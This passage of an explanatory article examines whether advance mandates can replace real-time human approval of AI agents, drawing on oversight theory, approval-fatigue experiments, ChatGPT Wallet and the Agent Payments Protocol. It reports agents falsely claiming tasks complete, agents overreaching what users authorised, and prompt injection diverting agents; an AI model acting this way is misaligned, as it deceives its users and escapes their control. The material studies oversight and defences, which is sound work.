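# Can advance mandates replace real-time human approval of AI agents?

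## Approving each action or setting terms in advance

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, sending or deleting, rather than only answering questions. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, gives the example of a system that monitors a household's gas tank, finds the cheapest propane supplier and arranges a refill. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal.

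A principal can keep control of an agent in two main ways. Under real-time approval, also called in-the-loop approval, a person accepts or refuses a specific action just before the agent carries it out. Under an advance mandate, the principal authorizes beforehand any action that meets stated terms, and the agent then acts without asking for approval each time. The actions that the terms allow are the mandate's scope.

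Whether an advance mandate can replace real-time approval matters more as agents take on more work. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If the leader had to approve each reply and each declined meeting, there would be little reason to have the agent.

### One flight, two kinds of permission

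Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a return flight under $600 that gets the user home by Friday evening. Under real-time approval, the agent finds a ticket and shows it to the user, who accepts or refuses it. The ticket might cost $540, with one change of planes and a landing at 7:10 p.m. on Friday. Under a mandate, the agent finds the same ticket and buys it, and the user learns of the purchase from the receipt. The instruction can be identical in both cases, but under real-time approval the agent asks the user again before paying.

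On an approval screen, the user judges a particular ticket at a particular price, whereas a mandate requires the user to judge a rule hours or days before the purchase. That rule also covers tickets the user will never see, including one for $599 that lands at 9:50 p.m. at an airport an hour farther from home. The agent, the payment software or the card issuer, rather than the user, must then compare the ticket with the terms.

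Users also have different information when they approve an action than when they write a mandate, and neither position is better in every respect. A user looking at an approval screen knows the actual offer and what has happened since the search began, such as a meeting running over. But the agent has usually chosen what appears on the screen, and may have left out the tickets it passed over. A user writing a mandate knows none of the offers, but has time to look up normal fares and think about what could go wrong.

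Baum and colleagues call a full set of advance terms a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content: the purposes of the delegation, the boundaries of what the agent may do, the wider considerations that should guide it when the rules don't cover a case, and the triggers for returning a matter to a person. The flight instruction has only a purpose and a boundary. It doesn't specify whether a night in an airport is acceptable or what the agent should do if the cheapest seat costs $610. A rule that sends an action back to the principal when it crosses a stated threshold is called a step-up. A mandate with a step-up combines advance terms with case-by-case approval, since the agent buys alone below the threshold and asks above it.

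### Monitoring, review and no oversight

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise automated machinery, divided the supervisor's work into five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Baum and colleagues use his scheme to classify setting terms in advance as part of planning and teaching.

Under monitoring with a stop button, the agent acts without asking while a person watches and can halt it. Protection depends on that person paying attention at the right moment. This suits the flight poorly, because a card payment is over in seconds. It suits a long task better, such as reorganising thousands of files.

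Review after the fact lets the user learn from the receipts or the log and change the terms for next time. It comes too late to prevent the purchase, but it can reveal patterns that no single approval would. In the correspondence example, the agent has a sound local reason for declining each meeting, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. The research leader would reject that pattern on sight, but might have approved each refusal individually.

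An agent with no oversight can appear to be operating under a mandate. If a user types "under $600" to an agent with unrestricted access to a credit card, the limit is only a request, and only the agent's own compliance prevents a $900 purchase.

| Form of oversight | What the person judges | When | Result if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time approval | One proposed ticket | Just before payment | No purchase |
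| Advance mandate | The terms for any ticket | Before the search | The agent buys a ticket within the terms |
| Monitoring with a stop button | The agent's conduct as it happens | During the task | The purchase goes ahead |
| Review after the fact | Completed purchases | Days or weeks later | The purchase stands |
| No oversight | Nothing | Never | The agent buys whatever it selects |

### What oversight is for

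Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of some AI systems. Oversight serves at least five purposes, though people often speak of it as a single safeguard. An advance mandate does not serve all of these purposes in the way that real-time approval does.

One purpose of both approval screens and mandates is to prevent bad actions. An approval screen can stop an agent from buying the wrong ticket if the user notices the mistake. A mandate can block a $900 ticket while the user is asleep, but only if its terms exclude that purchase.

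Oversight should also keep the user informed. Approving each action does this as a by-product, because the user sees what the agent is about to do. Under a mandate, the user finds out afterwards from receipts and logs. In both cases, the user needs a source more reliable than the agent's own account. Baum and colleagues cite a live test of deployed agents by Shapira and others, in which some agents reported a task as complete when the state of the underlying system showed it was not.

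A third job is to let the principal stop the agent. When each action needs approval, the principal can do this by not responding, but under a mandate they have to withdraw the mandate before it expires (revocation).

Approving each purchase also matters for responsibility, because it ties the purchase to a person's decision. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that under most payment regimes, a payment order is expected to be traceable to an authorised instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. A purchase under a mandate may have no instruction for that specific transaction, which they see as raising open questions about consent and liability. Baum and colleagues offer a moral answer, though not a legal one. In their view, a principal who sets the terms must answer for what the agent does, whether or not the principal is at fault, because the principal had an earlier opportunity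 to take precautions. The principal must explain and justify the terms, but may owe that explanation without deserving blame.

The last job is to make redress possible, meaning refund, reversal or compensation after the agent has acted. Evidence of what the user agreed to matters here, and it can count against the user. A user who approved the exact itinerary will struggle to complain about its landing time. The problem is different if the agent bought the $599 ticket to the distant airport. That purchase met every stated term and was therefore authorised, but it was not what the user wanted.

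### Can control come before the act?

A person may not seem to control a payment that an AI agent makes while that person is asleep. Philosophers and lawyers have argued over a graver version of this doubt in the debate on autonomous weapons, where the phrase "meaningful human control" arose. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. It argues that presence at the point of decision is not enough, because a person there can have too little information or too few options to influence the outcome, as when the whole task is to press a button whenever a light comes on.

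Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant facts and human reasons. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a later paper on how to design for the two conditions, compares this with the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the room temperature. The test is what the system would have done if those facts or reasons had been different. If the user had needed to be home by Thursday, the agent would have bought a different ticket, and if the fare had risen to $650 before payment, it would have bought none.

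Repeated good results do not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that successfully separated wolves from huskies but turned out to rely on the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. An agent that always bought the cheapest fare could similarly please its user for months, then book a Saturday arrival the first week the cheapest flight left late.

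Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases in which someone is responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier choice to drink and drive. A user who sets terms on Monday for a purchase on Wednesday has also made the decision that matters in advance, though unlike the driver, the user has done nothing wrong.

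Under these two conditions, terms set in advance can amount to control even when a tap on an approval screen does not. Baum and colleagues add that approval deals with reasons close to the act, such as whether to send this draft or take this seat, while a person's plans and commitments extend over many acts. An agent can respond to those plans and commitments only if they are in place before it starts. This argument is conceptual, supported by an imagined case and not by an experiment with users. Baum and colleagues treat advance terms as a complement to real-time intervention, not a replacement for it, and the terms themselves specify when a person must step in.

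The main objection comes from Peter Asaro and others in the weapons debate, who hold that control always requires a human operator to take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda has argued that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control need not be close in time to the act, but they doubt that procedures suffice, because a commander may follow them without understanding the weapon. They describe how control can then lapse without anyone intending harm, when the programmers know the system's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system.

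The objection is stronger in war partly because the stakes are higher than for an airline ticket, but two parts of it still apply to the ticket. First, terms set on Monday cannot reflect what the user learns on Wednesday. Second, just as the programmer and the commander each know things the other doesn't, the company knows where its agent tends to fail, while the user knows why Friday matters for the trip. Real-time approval handles the first problem well because the user decides at the moment of purchase. It helps much less with the second, since a user who overestimates the agent is likely to overestimate the ticket it proposes.

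### Approval at every purchase: ChatGPT Wallet

Commercial practice still relies on people making decisions close to the time of purchase. Davidovic and Tourpe observed in April 2026 that people typically remain involved in reviewing and finalising what an agent buys. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI announced that November, requires this involvement. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and that requires a security check for every purchase. It works through dots, OpenAI's personal agents, and is initially open to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

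In *OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*, Constantin (2026) explains that the user adds a card once but approves each purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. This creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the business sees the real card number. The card's existing protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as those over defective items.

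This arrangement supports all five jobs of oversight to some degree. It protects best against payments the user never approved, because a misbehaving agent cannot supply the user's face or fingerprint. It does less to ensure that the user approves carefully, since a fingerprint shows that the right person agreed to the flight but not that they checked the landing time.

Merchants can also reject an agent's purchase. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, notes that merchants' fraud systems may decline legitimate purchases by agents. Some businesses refuse agents altogether. United Airlines said in the week of the launch that it would block agents from booking tickets, so the flight example would fail there under either form of control.

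OpenAI expects that users will in time be able to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent by setting clear parameters", according to a statement quoted in Steele (2026), *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. The company's examples of parameters are spending limits, purchase categories and time periods. Users would approve purchases within these terms beforehand instead of confirming each one. Stronger safeguards would include clear records of authorisation and biometric checks, which would confirm who set the terms.

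In June, before the launch, Axios reported in *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) that OpenAI's coding agents might eventually buy computing services on their own within limits set by the user, although Visa and OpenAI did not yet know what this would look like for users.

OpenAI's example parameters cover only some of the flight's requirements. A spending limit could set the $600 ceiling, a category could restrict the agent to air travel, and a time period could restrict when it may pay. None of them ensures that the traveler is home by Friday evening, which is the main purpose of the booking.

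### The substitution claim

The substitution claim holds that, for some class of actions, a mandate protects the principal at least as well as real-time approval does in practice. This is harder to justify than switching to mandates for convenience. The case for substitution rests on six premises.

1. Real-time approval is weak enough in practice for a mandate to match it. The standard of comparison is the user with a phone in one hand, and not an ideal reviewer who reads every fare condition.
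2. Something other than the agent can check the terms. An agent that misreads an arrival time when it picks the flight may misread it again when it checks its own choice. The Agent Payments Protocol, a standard that ties an agent's purchases to digitally signed mandates, is one attempt to move the check elsewhere.
3. The principal can say in advance what is acceptable. A human assistant who knows the traveller fills many gaps without being told, and can ask about the rest. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent has no equally reliable source of shared understanding, so that more has to go into the terms.
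4. Standing consent keeps matching what the person wants. The Friday dinner may fall through, and an open-ended mandate to book a flight home every week can outlast the job that made it useful.
5. The person can stop the agent in time. A user who changes plans on Wednesday morning needs the revocation to reach whoever releases the money before the agent pays.
6. Someone can put right the errors that fall within the terms. For the $599 ticket to the wrong airport, this means that the airline, the card issuer or the agent's provider will bear the cost of a purchase that broke no rule.

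The premises don't all have to hold equally well for every action, because a strong one can make up for a weak one. If the airline refunds any ticket within a day, a vague definition of "evening" does the user little harm. But if an agent deletes files that have no backup, the user can't get them back, so the terms have to be right from the start.

The first premise determines how good the mandate has to be. If users catch nearly every bad ticket on the approval screen, a mandate needs almost flawless terms and checks to match them. But a simple spending limit might do as well as users who approve most of what appears there.

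## How well people review an agent's actions as they happen

The largest test of how users respond to permission prompts comes from programming, where an agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that most subscribers would get "auto mode" instead, in which a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this automated reviewer with people.

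### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, since only the displayed text had changed.

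The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only the testers stopped and how many only auto mode stopped, which is enough to calculate how many both stopped and how many neither did.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
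| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human reviewer to the automated one therefore raises the number caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second reviewer was most needed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. One would expect this drop from approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up. But fatigue can explain only part of the result, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Asking less often would therefore have a limited benefit with prompts of this kind.

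People probably review actions better at work than they did in this experiment. Unlike developers at work, testers lost nothing by approving the deletion of a production database, and they may reasonably have assumed that a paid study wouldn't do real harm. The prompts were also technical, and spotting a dangerous shell command takes more knowledge than reading "Buy this ticket for $540". Each session had only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether testers would have been more careful after a serious mistake. Anthropic also doesn't say how the vendor chose when the planted command would appear. People who click quickly may be more likely to reach prompt 50, so part of the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect who got that far.

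A high catch rate also means little on its own, since a reviewer that refused everything would catch all 1,053 commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post by Anthropic, reports that the automated reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded what a user had authorised. Anthropic wrote then that a user who reviewed every action carefully might be less protected after switching to auto mode, and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but noted that auto mode would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

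### Harm in real sessions

Evidence from real use points the same way, but it is weaker. Anthropic analyzed Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to data use. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 was comparable to deleting rows from a production database. At that level or above, 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval contained a harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. The rate was higher under manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

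The people in this comparison had their own code at stake, so the main worry about the testers doesn't apply to them. But they chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, not Claude Code sessions in general.

Anthropic also found that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate does not by itself show that users approve carelessly, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands that an attentive reviewer would also approve. Researchers can tell careful approval from reflex only by testing whether users catch a planted command or some other known error.

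### Fatigue, unreadable prompts and automation bias

Many developers admit to approving agents' requests with little or no review. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate because the answers were self-reported. One interviewee complained that the agent lost its speed advantage if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

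New users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, according to Anthropic usage data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, with some overlap, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which even an alert user can't see from the prompt.

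Even when they are fresh, people trust automated systems more than they should and scrutinise them less as a result, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews the evidence. People sometimes fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an omission error) or follow its advice despite evidence against it (a commission error). Experts do this too, and the bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to check. In London, police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

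Telling people to overrule the machine more often doesn't help much either. Green cites evidence that American judges frequently rejected algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Explanations can also increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. However, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed to override many of the errors of a child-welfare screening tool.

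Green surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Green concludes from the record above that such a rule can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable without making it safer. This happens when the rule allows the algorithm on condition that a person checks it, but the person can't do so reliably. The rule also shifts blame for any harm from the agency leaders who chose the algorithm to the front-line official who accepted its output.

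A consumer's approval screen could work in the same way. If an agent asks for approval forty times a day, the record of forty consents may protect the company in a dispute even if the user read none of the requests. The parallel is limited because Green is concerned with officials who decide about other people's bail or benefits, whereas someone buying a flight has more reason to read the request, since they will have to take the flight.

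### People supervising web and coding agents

Recent user studies have had people supervise agents that make realistic mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its steps. In the first study, employees of a large technology firm supervised several tasks at once. Participants and the agent together made errors in one of nine completed attempts at the simplest task, adding a pizza to a shopping cart. They made errors in ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In the most common error, which occurred in six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

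Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried to make the agent's work easier to check. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so the comparison is rough. Many people who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the last study, an interface built on the checklist helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

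*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also found misplaced confidence. Each of the 36 participants had six Python programming tasks and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement or failed on an unusual case. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

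Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent on a task was a much better indicator of success than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes when people fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

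People seem to review more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task the agent had obviously failed, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the pattern holds, it weakens the case for approval as a safeguard, because a good agent produces long runs of correct work between errors.

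These participants reviewed finished work and could run and test the code before moving on. A person facing an approval prompt can seldom do that, so 39% may overstate how well people review code in real time.

### Prompts that people do read

People still seem to review some actions more carefully than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents. Experienced users let the agent run without approving each step but interrupt more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

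Approval may therefore work well for prompts that are rare, easy to read and serious if answered wrongly, such as a request to make a single large purchase. The closest evidence comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which 22 people completed 16 tasks on mock shopping, social media and video sites. Each site contained one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box or a hidden term. Every participant did eight tasks alone and eight while watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a browser. They could approve the agent's actions by letting the recording run, or refuse by skipping the task.

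With Operator, participants avoided the trap more often on ten of the designs, equally often on four and less often on two. They avoided the pre-ticked boxes 80% of the time, up from 33%. Participants almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to, as it did before placing an order.

Operator itself accounts for some of this result. Tested without a supervisor, it avoided eleven of the designs and stopped to ask the user at the other five. The participants supervising it did worst on those same five, avoiding the forced registration only 25% of the time and the hidden information 33% of the time. People did not always notice the problem, then, when Operator handed the decision back to them. They also tended to focus on whatever the agent had picked. "I did not even see other ones," one participant said of the alternatives.

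Readable prompts about everyday actions did much better than shell commands in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and some purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach. One group of 34 people decided whether to approve each action after reading a plain-language description that included the data, recipient or amount involved.

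This group blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate at which the testers blocked dangerous commands. They took only about eight seconds over each decision, and 94% of the actions the task required still went ahead. Of the 34 people, 23 refused a $25 airport lounge pass and 27 refused a public post about the trip, but only four refused a phone call to confirm the flight.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to credit the whole gap to clear wording. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had frequent practice at spotting it. A user whose agent errs once in several hundred purchases gets no such practice. Participants also had none of their own money at stake, so none of these experiments tested the case that most favours approval, a rare prompt about a large sum. It is sensible to assume that a person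 would catch more than 60% of the plain mistakes on the screen for such a purchase, but nobody has measured this.

### The level a mandate has to match

The experiments do not yield a single standard. They measure different things, and the figures below are comparable only in a rough way.

| What people reviewed | Study | Share of errors they caught |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous command after 50 or more prompts | Anthropic | about 5% |
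| A dangerous command, all sessions | Anthropic | 13.6% |
| A silent defect in an agent's code | Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% |
| A wrong answer from a web agent | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 39% to 65%, depending on the display |
| An everyday action the user had not asked for | Yan | 59.6% |

A mandate's catch rate is the share of unwanted actions that its terms exclude, multiplied by the share of those excluded actions that the check on the terms stops. If the terms exclude half of what a user would object to and the check stops 95% of that half, the mandate catches about 48%. That is far more than the testers caught with shell commands, but less than Yan's participants caught with everyday requests. A mandate of this quality could therefore replace approval for shell commands, but could weaken protection if it replaced approval for everyday requests.

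So the first premise holds for frequent technical prompts but remains doubtful for occasional, readable ones. Even where it holds, it is not evidence for mandates as such. Auto mode's 89% doesn't measure how well a mandate performs because auto mode, unlike a spending limit, supplements its standing rules with a model that judges each action in light of what the user asked for during the session.

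Yan tested advance rules directly, and they did worse than approval. Before the simulated day began, a separate group of 35 people set one rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They blocked 97 of 245 overreach actions (39.6%), compared with 59.6% for the people who approved each action and 53.9% for a third group that had help from an automated reviewer. The gap between rules and approval remained statistically significant after Yan's corrections, but the gap between rules and automated review did not.

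Most of the failures came through the "ask" rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked. The experiment is a poor guide to what a precise, binding mandate could do, because most of these rules left the decision until the agent asked. It does show that letting people write rules doesn't guarantee better protection. Participants didn't notice the difference in protection either, and reported high control under all three arrangements.

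A mistake in a mandate can also affect more purchases than a mistake in approving a single purchase, because a carelessly written term allows every purchase that fits it until someone notices. Two safeguards that catch the same share of mistakes can therefore allow very different amounts of damage.

Matching a weak safeguard may not be enough. A mandate that stopped 15% of dangerous commands would do better than the testers, and so satisfy the substitution claim, but it would let the other 85% through. Green argues that agencies should have to show evidence that a proposed safeguard works before they adopt a system, rather than leave decisions to algorithms because human review fails. If nothing makes the system safe enough, they should not use it. For an agent that could delete a production database, that may mean giving it no access to the database.

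## How a mandate for an AI agent is written and checked

A mandate protects the principal only if something stops the actions that its terms exclude. The second premise of the substitution claim is that a check outside the agent can do this. Payment companies have long handled a simpler version of the problem when they decide whether a biller or an app may take money under consent that a customer gave months earlier.

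### The parts of a mandate

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) list what a record of an agent's authority should contain. They work for ChainIT, which builds software for keeping such records, but little in the list depends on its product. The record identifies the person who grants the authority and the agent that holds it. It states the purpose, the parties the agent may deal with, the types of transaction it may make, and the payment systems it may use. It also sets limits on each transaction and on their total, a period of validity, step-up thresholds, and rules for revoking the authority or passing it to another agent.

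A per-transaction limit of $600 doesn't stop an agent from buying ten tickets at $599 each. A total limit does, but only if somebody keeps track of what the agent has spent. Blackburn and colleagues point out that two simultaneous requests can together exceed the limit if both read the same balance before either payment reduces it. Their protocol therefore reserves part of the limit for a purchase before authorising it.

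A mandate also needs proof that the principal agreed to it and a party that checks each action against its terms. Three older forms of payment consent handle proof and checking differently from a mandate for an AI agent.

| | Direct debit (UK) | Card on file | Variable recurring payment (UK) | Agent mandate (AP2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The account holder | The cardholder | The account holder | The user |
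| Who holds it | The biller | The merchant | A regulated payment app | The shopping agent |
| Permitted actions | Collections by that biller | Charges by that merchant | Payments to a named payee | Purchases that meet the listed constraints |
| Limit per payment | None; the biller gives notice of the amount | None that the card issuer can see | A cap | An optional cap |
| Limit in total | None | None that the card issuer can see | A cap per period, such as a month | An optional budget for repeated purchases |
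| Expiry | None; it runs until someone cancels it | Usually none | An optional end date | Optional, but AP2 recommends the shortest workable period |
| Proof of consent | A paper, telephone or online instruction | The merchant's record of the agreement | The customer's approval at their own bank | A digitally signed mandate |
| Who checks a payment | The bank confirms that an instruction exists | The issuer checks the card, the funds and signs of fraud | The bank checks the payee and the caps | The merchant checks the goods; the wallet and card network check the payment |

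With a direct debit or a card on file, the company that receives the money also decides how much to take. If a gym raises its monthly charge from £30 to £45, the bank or card issuer has no agreed figure to compare with the new amount.

With a variable recurring payment, the customer agrees to limits that the bank enforces. Suppose a customer uses an app to move spare money into a savings account. The customer agrees to at most £100 per payment and £300 per month, then logs in to the bank, which displays the caps and records the consent. After that, the app can request payments without involving the customer. The bank refuses a payment of £120, or a fourth payment of £100 in the same month. The wording of a cap matters, because if the bank counts by calendar month, the app can move £300 on 31 January and another £300 the next day.

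A bank can enforce these caps without knowing what the money is for. A shopping agent's mandate also needs terms about the goods, which the bank can't normally check because it doesn't see what is in the basket.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers both the goods and the payment. Google introduced it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, the update allows "Human Not Present" payments, which an agent makes on instructions the user authorised beforehand.

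The FIDO Alliance is the industry association behind passkeys, which replace passwords. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the alliance's payments working group will develop AP2 further, along with a framework from Mastercard. The alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group. AP2's documentation still described version 0.2 in August 2026.

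EMVCo, the technical body for card payments, has released a draft framework for purchases by agents that may overlap with the first standard. The framework would give the parties to a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The details of both standards may change before they are widely used.

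AP2 can support real-time approval as well as advance mandates. In its "Human Present" mode, the user sees the finished basket and approves it. In "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves a set of constraints and leaves. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

- The **shopping agent** finds products and assembles the purchase. AP2 expects an AI model to fill this role.
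- The **Trusted Surface** is the screen on which the user sees the terms and approves them. It must run on ordinary code, with no AI model involved.
- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for a purchase.
- The **merchant** sells the goods and signs a statement of the basket and its price.
- The **merchant payment processor** handles the payment for the merchant.

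The merchant, the credential provider and the processor may communicate through AI models, but the checks on a mandate must run in ordinary code. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads divert it from its task. They therefore treat every AI agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker.

The terms go into two documents. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay and to whom, and goes to the credential provider, the processor and, if there is one, the card network. This separation limits what each company learns about the user. An "open" mandate contains the user's constraints, and a "closed" mandate describes one purchase made under them.

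AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the sequence for a purchase in the user's absence:

1. The user describes the task. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate, and repeats back to the user what it expects to buy.
2. The Trusted Surface displays the terms. The user confirms them with a fingerprint or a similar check, and the Trusted Surface signs both mandates. Each contains the agent's public key.
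3. The user leaves, and the agent shops. The merchant returns a signed checkout with the goods and the price.
4. The agent creates a closed version of each mandate for that checkout and signs both with its private key, which matches the public key in the open mandates.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and the payment constraints. If everything matches, it releases a payment token for that purchase.
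6. The agent sends the token to the merchant with the open and closed Checkout Mandates. The merchant checks the goods against the constraints, and its processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, which can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

Both closed mandates contain a cryptographic hash of the merchant's checkout, which is a short code computed from the checkout's contents. A thief who steals an approved payment therefore can't attach it to a different basket.

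The agent's key protects the open mandate, which isn't yet tied to any purchase. Without this protection, anyone who copied the mandate could use it to buy goods that fit its terms. The key offers less protection against a hijacked agent, which may still be able to sign with it. One safeguard in the documentation is to have ordinary code check each closed mandate before it is signed.

Making a mandate expire quickly also limits the damage. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. But this is only a recommendation, and an agent waiting for a fare to fall may need a mandate that lasts for days.

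The rule against reuse is mandatory but harder to enforce. An agent that has presented an open mandate may not present another for the same task until it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Without this rule, an agent could buy a ticket from each of two airlines, and both airlines would see a valid purchase. The credential provider or the card network could notice the duplicate, but AP2 allows rather than requires them to reject overlapping mandates. The main defence is the agent provider's software, which must keep the receipts out of the AI model's reach.

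For repeated purchases, such as a weekly grocery order, the user can sign a budget and a recurrence constraint, which sets how often and how many times the agent may buy. Whoever checks the budget must add up the earlier payments.

AP2 also lets one company fill several or all of the five roles. The agent's provider might supply both the Trusted Surface and the wallet. Ordinary code would still catch a price that the AI model had misread, but the user would depend on the provider to write that code honestly and run it correctly. The premise is stronger if a bank or wallet unconnected to the provider enforces the limits.

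### The flight as a set of constraints

Suppose that on Monday every suitable flight costs more than $600, and the user tells the agent to buy one if the price falls by Wednesday night. The agent finds three itineraries that reach the user's home airport by 9 p.m. on Friday, on two airlines that accept purchases by agents. Assuming that each itinerary has a fixed identifier, the open mandates could contain these terms:

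| Term | AP2 constraint | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket for any of the three itineraries | Line items: three identifiers, quantity 1 | The airline |
| Sold by one of the two airlines | Allowed merchants | The airline |
| Paid only to one of those airlines | Allowed payees | Credential provider and card network |
| Less than $600 | Amount range: at most 59,999 cents, in US dollars | Credential provider and card network |
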